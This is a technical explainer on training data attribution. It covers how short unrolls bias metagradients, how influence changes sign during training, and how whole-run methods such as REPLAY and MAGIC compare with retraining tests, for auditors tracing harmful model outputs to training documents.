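A smaller $A$ now always allows a smaller $A$ later, so there is nothing to trade off. The same is true with many directions if the problem is spherical, meaning that they all have the same curvature and the same noise. (This proof is for SGD without momentum.)

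Choosing both the learning rate and the momentum greedily is also optimal on a quadratic without noise, because the steps then match those of the conjugate gradient method, which reaches the lowest loss that any gradient-based optimizer can reach in the same number of steps. When Wu and colleagues repeated the 1,000-direction test without noise, the greedy and optimized schedules coincided. In this model, then, the bias requires both noise and bad conditioning (curvatures that differ greatly between directions), and neural network training usually has both.

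### The size of the bias in neural networks

In an offline experiment, Wu and colleagues repeatedly trained a small network on handwritten digits and adjusted its learning rate schedule after each run. The schedule was

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_0}{(1+t/5000)^\beta}$$

and they tuned both the initial rate $\eta_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ for the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best exponent for 100 steps was more than 100 times the best one for 20,000. For a sense of scale, an exponent of 1 cuts the learning rate to a fifth by step 20,000, while an exponent of 100 cuts it to a seventh within the first 100 steps.

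They then trained networks for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The schedule tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the one tuned for the full length. Classification error differed less, but even the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, looking five steps ahead. They used the same digits and also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. From widely different starting values, the method quickly reduced the learning rate to very small values, and training became very slow. They gave the tuning method far more computation than would be practical, so that a bad result would point to the short horizon and not to careless tuning.

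They also tried removing the noise by using the same batch for all five look-ahead steps, but the learning rates then became so large that training was unstable. The look-ahead steps no longer resembled the training they were supposed to predict.

Later results are less uniform. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) presents a method that adjusts learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a pull toward smaller parameters) during training while looking back only five steps. An appendix compares five-step horizons with full ones on shortened runs of 200 steps for three small regression datasets (Energy and Power from the UCI collection, and Kin8nm) and 1,000 steps for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

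The full-horizon method had a mean test error about half that of exact differentiation over five steps on Energy and Power, and almost 40 percent lower on Kin8nm. On Fashion-MNIST both methods had a mean test loss of 0.45. The gains probably overstate the effect of the horizon, because the full-horizon method used 30 to 50 times as much computation. It also restarted training after each adjustment, so its last run began with tuned settings, while the five-step method had to recover from random settings partway through its only run.

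On the original Energy task of 4,000 steps, using the full horizon gave a mean error of 5.2, compared with 0.93 for a five-step horizon. The full horizon required so much computation that only 30 adjustments were possible, compared with 400 for the five-step horizon. Clarke and colleagues conclude that short-horizon bias is one consideration among several.

The pattern doesn't fit the noisy quadratic very well either. In the main UCI and Kin8nm experiments, every update used the full training set, and the shortened runs appear to have done the same, so there was no batch noise. On Fashion-MNIST, each update used a batch of 50 images, yet a longer horizon didn't help. One reason may be that the proof for noise-free problems assumes a quadratic loss and an exact choice at each step, and neither condition held for these networks. An auditor therefore can't infer the size of the bias from the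 amount of noise in a run.

### From learning rates to training examples

All these results are about choosing settings, but they also matter for data attribution. In plain SGD, multiplying the weight of every example in a batch by some factor has the same effect as multiplying that step's learning rate by the same factor. The derivative with respect to the learning rate therefore determines the sum of the batch's attribution scores. If a short horizon makes the learning rate look too high, it also makes the batch as a whole look harmful to the training loss.

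The two-direction example shows this for the first update at a learning rate of 1. Making that update slightly smaller would have lowered the expected loss one step later but raised it slightly after 220 steps. If the auditor measured the first batch's scores after one step, their sum would therefore have the wrong sign.

This constrains only the sum, not which document ranks first, and only when the query follows the training loss. A harmful response may become more likely while the training loss falls. The thousandfold difference in training loss also doesn't carry over to scores. A tuning method with a short horizon makes the same kind of mistake at every adjustment, and each cut in the learning rate slows all later training. An auditor scores a run that has already happened, so the errors don't build up this way.

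The condition about noise doesn't carry over either, because attribution compares two runs that use the same later batches. On the noisy quadratic, the random shifts are identical in both runs and cancel out, leaving a displacement that shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta h$ at every step. An early score can still be wrong without any noise.

Suppose a document's update lowers the loss on a harmful response by 5 units through a steep direction with $h=1$, and raises it by 1 unit through a flat direction with $h=0.001$. The learning rate is 0.1, and the query stays equally sensitive to both directions. At first the document lowers the loss by a net 4 units, making the harmful response more likely. The steep part shrinks by a tenth at each step, so after 16 steps it is smaller than the flat part and the net effect has changed sign. After 100 steps the document raises the loss by almost 1 unit. A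 dot product would flag the document as a likely cause of the harmful behavior, although the document's lasting effect is to make that behavior less likely.

If curvature were the same in every direction, all displacements would shrink at the same rate, and documents that entered training at the same step would keep their ranking no matter when their effects were measured. The query's gradient would also have to keep pointing the same way, which is doubtful in a network that is still learning.

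### How influence changes during training

Retraining has confirmed that an example's influence can change sign. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network to match eight objects with 15 features. The objects formed a hierarchy, from animals and plants, to mammals and birds, to individual kinds such as dog and cat. The network learned the broad distinctions first.

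They retrained the network without the dog and compared the two networks' losses on the other objects throughout training. Early on, the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals and the network was learning to tell animals from plants. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, including the dog raised its loss on the sparrow. Every update used all eight objects, so batch noise didn't cause the reversal.

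In a second test they removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. They measured the loss only during those 100 epochs, so the test shows how the immediate effect depends on timing, but not how much of the effect remained at the end of the run.

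This network has enough capacity to fit all eight objects exactly, so with enough training the loss on the sparrow would approach zero with or without the dog, and very little of the dog's effect would remain. An auditor who measured that effect halfway through training could report a large benefit or a large harm that would not be present in the finished model.

For language models, Lee, Smith and colleagues used an estimate that avoids retraining. They made many slightly perturbed copies of a checkpoint and measured how closely the losses on two pieces of text varied together across the copies. On the toy network, this estimate tracked the retraining results, although they had chosen its settings to give the best match.

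In Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters, opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other very early in training, but this effect soon reversed. The influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to strengthen after about 128 steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. These results are less certain than those from the toy network, because nobody retrained the model to check the reversal for brackets.

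An example's influence also depends on when it enters training. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1 percent of the Pile, a large public text collection, and scored each batch by its effect on the final model's loss. After they adjusted for the learning rate, influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for much longer, and then rose steadily toward the end. They attribute the early peak to gradients that were large at the start and then shrank rapidly, leaving fewer strong corrections. The influence of data from the middle of the run faded as similar text followed it.

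They also followed groups of examples from one checkpoint to the next. The earliest group lost much of its influence but still ended above later groups. Examples from the low stretch kept losing influence until they ranked below data the model saw later. Ranking the groups at an intermediate checkpoint would therefore give a different order from ranking them at the end.

Early in training, attribution can rank another passage above an exact copy of the query. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and used a copy of a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of war scored higher than the original passage, which had the highest score at the checkpoints after the second and third epochs.

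These scores come from an approximation that treats the optimizer as plain SGD, estimates curvature from gradients and compresses the gradients heavily. The retraining checks used small digit classifiers. For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between the estimated effects and the effects measured by retraining, across 100 examples, was 0.82 when an example was left out of only the last epoch and 0.68 when it was left out of all ten. The three-part pattern also isn't universal. When Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, influence didn't rise at the end.

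The changes in sign also complicate scores that cover the whole run. Lee, Smith and colleagues warn that an example's contributions from different stages can cancel. If an example strengthened a behavior early and weakened it later by the same amount, its total score would be zero. That score would correctly give the effect of removing the example from the whole run, but it would hide the example's role at each stage.

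### Behaviors that appear suddenly

Early measurement is least reliable when a behavior stays weak for a long time and then grows quickly. The linear network learns each distinction in this way. If full strength is 1 and the starting strength is $g_0$, the equation that Lee, Smith and colleagues use for its strength can be written, with training time $x$ in suitable units, as

$$g(x)=\frac{e^x}{e^x-1+1/g_0}$$

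Suppose that, without some early documents, a harmful behavior would start at a strength of 0.001, and that the documents double this to 0.002.

| Training time $x$ | Strength without the documents | Strength with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.687 | 0.164 |
| 12 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The effect grows to 164 times its initial size while the behavior is strengthening rapidly, then almost disappears as both runs approach full strength. A score from the start of training would miss nearly all of the documents' effect on a model released at $x=7$. If the model were released at $x=12$ instead, the documents would mainly have changed when the behavior appeared, and a score from $x=7$ would greatly exaggerate their effect on the behavior's final strength.

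An early score can also be exactly zero for data that the behavior depends on. Suppose a behavior's strength is the product $ab$ of two parameters that both start at zero. Early documents raise $a$ to 1, and much later a different set raises $b$ to 1. While $b$ is still zero, changing $a$ does not change $ab$, so a dot product at an early checkpoint scores the early documents zero. Yet without them the finished model would not have the behavior. A look-ahead of 50 or 500 steps also gives zero unless it reaches the documents that raise $b$.

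Lee, Smith and colleagues found a delayed effect of this kind in a transformer with 3 million parameters. They studied induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. In the ordinary run, these heads formed gradually, at around step 7,000 of 15,000. In other runs, the researchers gave the training loss on tokens in repeated patterns four times its usual weight for a single window of 500 steps. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order.

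Giving these tokens extra weight in the earliest windows delayed induction heads or kept stable ones from forming. Extra weight in steps 2,000 to 2,500 barely changed when the heads formed, while extra weight in windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made them form sooner, in some cases as early as step 5,000. All the runs used the same starting point, so the timings might differ with another. The runs also tested induction, which is a useful skill, not a harmful behavior.

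For the earliest windows, more data of the right kind did not make the behavior appear sooner, contrary to the usual assumption. Measuring induction at step 500 would not have revealed this, because induction heads were still thousands of steps from forming in the ordinary run. If a harmful behavior appeared late in training, an auditor could likewise mistakenly treat a near-zero early score as evidence that the data played no part.

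## Can the whole training run be differentiated instead?

If early measurements are misleading, an auditor could measure the behavior on the finished model and follow its gradient back through every update. This derivative accounts for the whole run, but it is a product with a factor for each training step, and over a long run it can become too large for a computer to represent. Even when it doesn't, the derivative may be accurate only for changes far smaller than removing a document.

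### Why long unrolls fail

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, explain the problem using the derivative of the final loss with respect to the learning rate. After $T$ steps of gradient descent, this derivative is

$$\frac{d\ell(\theta_T)}{d\eta}=-\,g_T^\top\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left[\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_j)\right]g_i$$

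where $g_i$ is the gradient at step $i$ and $H_j$ is the Hessian at step $j$. The product in brackets is the same one that carries a training example's effect through later steps, so if it explodes, the attribution scores explode too.

Along a direction with curvature $h$, the factor $1-\eta h$ enlarges a displacement if $h$ is negative or if $\eta h$ is more than 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of −0.05 gives a factor of 1.005, so the displacement grows by 0.5 percent per step. After 1,000 steps it is 147 times its original size, and after 30,000 steps about $10^{65}$ times. A number that starts at 1 and grows at this rate exceeds the 32-bit floating-point limit (about $3.4\times10^{38}$) after about 17,800 steps. This fits a 30,518-step pretraining run by Lee and colleagues, in which the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step and 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed.

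A score of $10^{65}$ would fit in 64-bit arithmetic, which can store numbers up to about $10^{308}$, but it would be useless even if exact. It would imply that removing one document changes the loss by $10^{65}$, which is absurd. The slope would be correct only for an extremely small change in the document's weight.

Metz and colleagues show how this happens with a single parameter $w$ and the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$. This loss has a minimum of 0 at $w=0$ and a deeper one of about −3.1 near $w=3.6$. Training starts at $w=-1.2$ and uses momentum. With low momentum, $w$ settles in the shallow minimum. With slightly more, it passes through the shallow minimum and settles in the deeper one. With more still, it swings back and forth between them before settling.

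After a few training steps, the loss is a smooth function of the momentum. After many steps, the function is nearly flat, with jumps where a small change in momentum makes the run end in the other minimum. The derivative is then close to zero almost everywhere and very large at the jumps, so it never predicts the actual change of 3.1. An auditor has the same problem if removing a document would make training end in a different solution.

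Neural networks can be just as sensitive. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with the optimizer Adam, using 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed. The rates differed by at most about 1 percent, yet the runs produced very different models. But these rates are about 150 times higher than 0.001, which the team describes as close to optimal for another small network, so ordinary training may be much less sensitive.

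Dividing the run into consecutive windows and adding up their scores avoids long products, but the total leaves out any effect an update has after its own window ends. Metz and colleagues did the equivalent when they tuned Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier over 10,000 steps. With short windows, the summed gradient was anti-correlated with the true one, and the tuning moved the learning rate away from a nearly optimal starting value. Windows of 1,000 steps or more did better.

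### Retracing the run with REPLAY

A whole-run derivative also requires a lot of storage, because the calculation goes through the training states (the parameters and the optimizer's running averages) from last to first. Saving all of them is impractical for a large model. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, present an algorithm called REPLAY that saves a few states and recreates the rest as needed. Training has to be deterministic, so that restarting from a saved state with the same batches and random choices gives exactly the same parameters.

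For a run of 1,000 steps, split ten ways at each level, REPLAY works like this:

1. Train the model and save the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Reload step 900, train to the end again, and save every tenth state from 900 to 990.
3. Reload step 990 and save each of the ten states from 990 to 999.
4. Differentiate backward through these ten updates, add the results to the examples' scores, and delete the ten states.
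5. Reload step 980 and repeat. After finishing the last hundred steps, go back to step 800, and continue in this way to the beginning.

This never needs more than about 30 saved states. With a $k$-way split, the number of saved states grows in proportion to $k\log_k T$, and the algorithm runs the training $1+\log_k T$ times, or four times in this example. For Lee and colleagues' 152-million-parameter run, a ten-way split would need about 50 saved states and six training runs. The saved parameters would take about 30 gigabytes instead of 56 terabytes. A larger $k$ needs more storage but fewer runs.

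Engstrom and colleagues report that REPLAY stays exact even for models with billions of parameters trained for thousands of steps. An earlier approach saved no states and recovered each one by running the updates in reverse, but they point out that even plain SGD isn't reversible and that rounding errors cause problems in practice.

### Training has to be smooth

REPLAY solves the storage problem but doesn't stop gradients from exploding. Engstrom and colleagues found that it often returned infinite metagradients on ordinary training recipes. They attribute this to a lack of metasmoothness, meaning that a small change to the training setup can abruptly change the slope of the outcome.

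To test for it, they train the model three times: with the original setup $z$, after a small step $h$ in some direction $v$, and after another step of the same size. If $f$ is the resulting loss, they compare the slopes of the two steps:

$$S=\frac{1}{h}\left|\frac{f(z+2hv)-f(z+hv)}{h}-\frac{f(z+hv)-f(z)}{h}\right|$$

If the three losses are 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04, the two slopes are equal and $S$ is zero. If they are 1.00, 1.02 and 0.90, the loss rises over one step and falls over the next, so the slope at the start doesn't predict the effect of a larger change. The test doesn't use a metagradient, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't affect it.

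The version used in practice is based on the trained parameters instead of the loss. It measures whether each parameter moved in the same direction both times, with more weight on the parameters that moved most. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Engstrom and colleagues applied this to ResNet-9, a small image classifier, by slightly changing the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Standard training recipes were not metasmooth. Widening the layers, reducing the output scale and moving a normalization step before the nonlinearity all made training more metasmooth, with a minor loss of accuracy. The smoothness score strongly predicted how far the researchers could raise the validation loss by following metagradients.

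A developer has to make these choices before training. An auditor can test an existing recipe but can't make the existing model smooth. Retraining with a smoother recipe would produce a different model, whose behavior would have different causes.

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that if training isn't smooth, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict the effect of removing data well. That would rule out nearly all known attribution methods, including those that need much less compute. Their workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, which they found is enough to make the rest of the run smooth. The data from those first steps gets no score, so the audit covers a long window of training rather than the whole run.

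### How well whole-run scores predict removal

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses REPLAY to differentiate a query with respect to the weight of every training example. They tested it on ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on instructions. For Gemma they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed.

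To test MAGIC, researchers removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with all randomness fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test examples. With 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on ResNet-9, while existing methods scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while the others were off by orders of magnitude.

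The comparison methods were TRAK, which compresses gradients from several trained models, and EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions. The test may be somewhat unfair to them. TRAK averages over several models to predict average behavior, but the test measures predictions for one particular model. Auditors usually need predictions for a particular model, so MAGIC's advantage still matters.

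MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 percent. They attribute this to curvature, since a slope predicts the effect of small changes to the data almost perfectly but becomes less accurate as the changes grow. They removed data at random and did not test removing a coherent group, such as all the documents that give the same bad advice. They also predicted ordinary test losses rather than harmful responses.

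### Many queries at once

MAGIC computes a separate metagradient for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on a single GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's total computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows. Tracing 500 harmful responses with MAGIC would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

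If the auditor only wants to explain the average loss on those responses, one metagradient is enough, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* uses the same fact to estimate separate scores for many queries. Each replay computes the scores for a weighted mix of queries, and an extra forward pass measures how much each query's scores overlap with those of the mix. The method then approximates each query's scores by combining the scores of the mixes.

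The paper presents two ways of choosing the mixes. MAGE chooses them to minimize the total squared error across all scores, and SPELL chooses them to maximize the average LDS, which counts every query equally. The tests used 500 queries on ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the average LDS with 1 percent of the training data removed.

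| Method | Replays | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, every query separately | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Individual queries instead of mixes | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Using a tenth of the replays keeps well under half of the accuracy. Better mixes probably wouldn't help much. Even 50 mixes chosen with full knowledge of the exact scores reached only 0.39 on ResNet-9 and 0.46 on the language model. The scores for 500 queries seem too varied to reconstruct from 50 mixes.

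The last row of the table understates how useful the method can be to an auditor, because it averages 50 queries measured exactly with 450 estimated from them. If those 50 have the usual LDS of 0.91 on ResNet-9, the other 450 average only about 0.15. An auditor who has to explain a few serious incidents should therefore use the replays on those incidents.

A small total error can also be misleading. With 100 replays on ResNet-9, MAGE's error was 16 percent of the overall size of the scores, but its LDS was 0.34. Queries with large scores dominate the total error, so it can be small even when the rankings for most other queries are poor.

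*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the query in advance. It gives all the example weights a small random change and carries the effect forward through training, including second-order and higher terms. Repeating this with many random changes produces a compressed record of how the trained model depends on its data. Researchers can use this record to predict how removing particular documents would have changed any measurement, including one on a harmful response that nobody had seen when the record was made.

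The higher-order terms can in principle account for effects that aren't additive, such as those of a thousand documents that repeat the same bad advice. Gunn's guarantee assumes what the paper calls stability, which requires these terms to shrink quickly as the order rises. The faster they shrink, the more deletions the guarantee covers.

The required computation and storage grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the prediction error. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 times the computation of training and the storage of 100 models, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Gunn has checked the stability assumption only in a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, so the method's usefulness for large models is unknown.

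### Removing the bias from short windows

Some researchers keep most of the calculation short and remove the truncation bias by adding randomness. Beatson and Adams (2019), in *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, start from the fact that a full-length gradient $G_H$ is the sum of the changes from each horizon to the next:

$$G_H=G_1+(G_2-G_1)+(G_3-G_2)+\cdots+(G_H-G_{H-1})$$

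Their method picks one of these terms at random and divides it by the probability of picking it. Most picks can be short and need little compute, and the expected value of the result is still exactly the full-length gradient.

Suppose a document's score is 4 when the auditor follows the gradient for 10 steps, 1 for 100 steps and −1 for all 1,000 steps. The three terms are 4, −3 and −2. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the possible estimates are 8, −10 and −10. Their expected value is −1, the correct score, but their standard deviation is 9.

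An optimizer can average this noise out over many updates, but an auditor would need 324 random picks to reduce the standard error to 0.5. About 65 of those picks would follow the gradient through the whole run, and doing that once is enough to get the exact value, −1.

Beatson and Adams also show that the terms must shrink quickly to keep the noise and average compute bounded for long runs. Terms that shrink like a power of the horizon $n$ must shrink faster than $1/n^{1.5}$. When the gradient explodes, the terms grow instead.

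The experimental results were mixed even for optimization. In tuning a learning rate for a digit classifier, picking single terms converged faster than fixed truncation. The full-length gradient reached a slightly better final loss but took much longer. A variant called Russian roulette, which keeps adding terms until a random stopping point, converged very poorly. On a text model with 5.9 million parameters, the method sped up early training but then fell back on the full-length calculation and became slightly slower than it.

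Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through training altogether. They change the settings $\lambda$ by a random amount $\epsilon$, train once with $\lambda+\epsilon$ and once with $\lambda-\epsilon$, and compare the final losses $L$:

$$\hat g=\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\left[L(\lambda+\epsilon)-L(\lambda-\epsilon)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the change. Averaging this estimate over many random changes gives the slope of a smoothed version of the loss, without the jumps that make ordinary metagradients explode. Metz and colleagues compared it with backpropagation for the same smoothed loss while training a learned optimizer (a small neural network that computes another network's updates). Backpropagation's variance was about five orders of magnitude lower at first, but about twenty orders higher by the end.

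Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, adapt evolution strategies to short windows. ES-Single keeps the same random change for a whole training run but uses the losses from each window to update the settings during the run. They tested it on an artificial problem with one setting whose effect is negative in the short term and positive in the long term. Truncated backpropagation moved the setting in the wrong direction with both 10 and 100 steps, while ES-Single could find the right value with as few as four random changes at a time.

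ES-Single is provably unbiased if the loss is a quadratic function of the settings. Its total variance is then $(P+1)\|\nabla L\|^2$ for each pair of runs, where $P$ is the number of settings. The variance doesn't depend on the number of windows, but it grows with the number of settings, which is a serious problem for attribution because every training example has its own weight. For the 5.9 million blocks in Lee and colleagues' 152-million-parameter run, the noise from one pair would be about 2,400 times as large as the gradient. Reducing it to the size of the gradient would take about 5.9 million pairs, or almost 12 million training runs. Deleting each block in turn and retraining would take half as many runs and would measure each effect directly.

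ES-Single's short windows don't help an auditor either. The method saves time by updating the settings before a run finishes, but an auditor keeps the settings fixed. With fixed settings, ES-Single is mathematically the same as running an evolution strategy over the whole training run.

### The tradeoff in reinforcement learning

*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) measured gradient bias and variance in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions. Changing a training setting changes the agent's behavior, which changes the data it collects later. Ordinary backpropagation misses this effect, so even a gradient computed over the whole training run is biased unless it is corrected.

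The experiment used a simple task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The two settings were the agent's learning rates early and late in training. The experiment compared each estimate with a precise reference gradient at 25 combinations of these settings.

Longer windows generally had less bias, but without the correction the differences were small compared with the variation between settings, so a longer window may sometimes be worse. The corrected full-length gradient was unbiased, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the uncorrected one-step gradient, partly because the one-step gradient was only about a tenth the size of the true gradient. A full-length evolution strategy had lower variance than the unbiased gradient.

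In a harder task, where an agent searched a grid for rewards that changed over time, the window length largely determined which solution the tuning reached. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. The evolution strategy learned quickly but then became unstable. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that every estimator they tried has severe drawbacks.

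Most of this variance comes from random actions, so the numbers don't apply to fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, where REPLAY can repeat the run exactly. But if a chatbot was also trained with reinforcement learning, removing a document could change the responses the chatbot generated during training, and therefore its later updates. Replaying the recorded responses holds them fixed, so an auditor who does this misses that part of the document's effect.

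### When an auditor can use the whole run

For the health chatbot with 1,000 fine-tuning steps, a whole-run gradient is realistic if the developer has kept the starting checkpoint, the training code, the random seeds and every batch in order. The training recipe also has to be smooth enough, and the software and hardware must reproduce the original updates exactly. The score for the bad advice at step 400 would then include its effect through all the later steps. Each query would take about as much compute as a few fine-tuning runs.

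This would cover only the fine-tuning, so the forum posts from pretraining would still get no score. The strongest language-model results above have the same limit, since MAGIC's tests on GPT-2 and Gemma-2B and the TinyStories test all scored only fine-tuning data.

Most auditors cannot feasibly compute gradients through a whole pretraining run. Each query would take several times as much compute as pretraining itself, and the gradients may overflow over a long run unless the developer has chosen a smooth training recipe. For these auditors, differentiating through a short window is the only practical way to get an exact derivative.

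If the developer didn't record the data order or save the optimizer state, the auditor can't replay even a short stretch of the original run. The remaining options are to train a new branch from a checkpoint or to use an approximation that needs only checkpoints, such as gradient dot products or SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' attribution method for models trained in several stages.

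## How well do short-window scores predict what retraining shows?

An auditor who can't differentiate through a whole pretraining run needs to know whether scores from a shorter window are accurate enough to act on. Two 2026 studies tested such scores by removing data and retraining. Lee and colleagues varied the window length, and Deng and colleagues measured how the error depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps left after an example enters training.

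### Windows in a model that was learning arithmetic

Lee and colleagues trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. They tested the models on 200 problems in the missing order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying the result by 3. They used the loss on the correct solution as the query and scored the training data in blocks of 512 tokens. Models trained only on web text solved none of the 200 problems.

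Scoring the whole 30,518-step run of the 86-million-parameter model failed, with 44.7 percent of the scores overflowing. The researchers then clipped the metagradient, shrinking it whenever it got too large. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. They removed only 12 subsets per seed, so chance alone often produces values this large, but a moderate correlation can't be ruled out either. Clipping can also distort the ranking, because the calculation works backward through the run and each clip shrinks the scores of all earlier blocks relative to later ones.

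The software probably wasn't the cause. The team used Bergson, an open-source attribution library. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used the same library in *Bergson* to differentiate through an entire fine-tuning run of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. These whole-run scores had an LDS of 0.98 when checked against 400 retrained models. SOURCE, which needs only a few checkpoints, reached 0.39, and EK-FAC reached 0.26. Whole-run differentiation can therefore work well when the run is short and starts from a trained model.

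Lee and colleagues checked the short windows by removing random sets containing 1 percent of a window's blocks and retraining from the checkpoint at the window's start. The table gives results for the 86-million-parameter model.

| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

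With 256 blocks per step, the scores were useful at 100 steps but not at 400. This doesn't establish 100 steps as a safe limit, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of window length from that of batch size. Every window with 512 blocks per step lasted 25 steps, and nobody ran the 100-step version that would have separated the two effects. A window with 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. If it used as much data as the windows with 128 and 512 blocks per step, it lasted 200 steps, so either its length or its small batches could explain the low score.

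On the 152-million-parameter model, the researchers placed four 100-step windows at different points in learning. Each window used 512 blocks per step.

| Stage | Problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS | Range across queries | Typical change in loss from removing 1% of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.2% |
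| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.1% |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 | 0.99 to 0.99 | 1.1% |

The changes in loss were tiny, yet the scores ranked them almost correctly. The predictions were weakest in the window where the model was just starting to solve the problems, which is the stage an auditor would most want to explain, but even there they were good for every query.

The gradient dot product did far worse than the unrolled scores. On the same removed subsets, its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger one. The unrolled scores reached 0.57 to 0.99 in those windows. The dot products still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so an auditor who judged them by plausibility would have accepted them. It isn't clear how much of the failure came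 from ignoring later steps, because the plain dot product also ignores how AdamW rescales gradients.

### What these tests leave open

An auditor can't expect the LDS of 0.99 from one of these windows to hold on a stretch of the original run. The windows were branches trained on new data, with larger batches and a constant learning rate. Each block appeared twice in a window, while blocks in the original run appeared only once. Altogether, a 100-step window presented as many blocks as 800 steps of the original run.

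Batch size could matter a great deal. One block makes up about 0.2 percent of a batch of 512 and about 1.6 percent of a batch of 64. Removing it from the larger batch disturbs training less, so a first-order approximation is more likely to hold. An auditor who replayed the original batches would use 64 blocks per step, the batch size at which the smaller model's window scored 0.08. That score may have been low because the window was too long, not because the batch was small. Lee and colleagues didn't test a replay, so the auditor would have to run a retraining test on the replayed stretch.

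The query was also a loss, which changed within the windows while accuracy hardly did. The largest rise in the number of problems solved was from 1 to 8, and the number didn't change in the 25-step windows. Suppose the health chatbot started giving dangerous advice somewhere between two checkpoints thousands of steps apart. Scores from a 100-step window between them could correctly rank the documents that made such advice slightly more likely, but the window could miss the period when the advice began to appear in the chatbot's answers.

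Arithmetic is also an unusually clean target, because every problem has one correct solution in one fixed format. On problems within their training range, the models answered up to 99 percent correctly in mathematical notation but at most 2 percent in English. Even for test problems of the same kind in the same format, the block rankings from different queries correlated at only 0.08 to 0.42. An auditor who used a single harmful response as the query would probably get a ranking specific to that response. Harmful medical advice can take many more forms than these problems, so its rankings might differ even more.

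### Individual blocks and families of data

The scores of individual blocks in one run give a developer no basis for leaving high-scoring documents out of the next model. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that contained the same blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlations between the windows' scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between runs with different seeds, the correlations were 0 to 0.08, and the top 5 percent of blocks overlapped about as much as random lists would. Scores can predict retraining well within one run and still fail to transfer to another, because a block's effect depends on the exact state of the model and on the data that follows.

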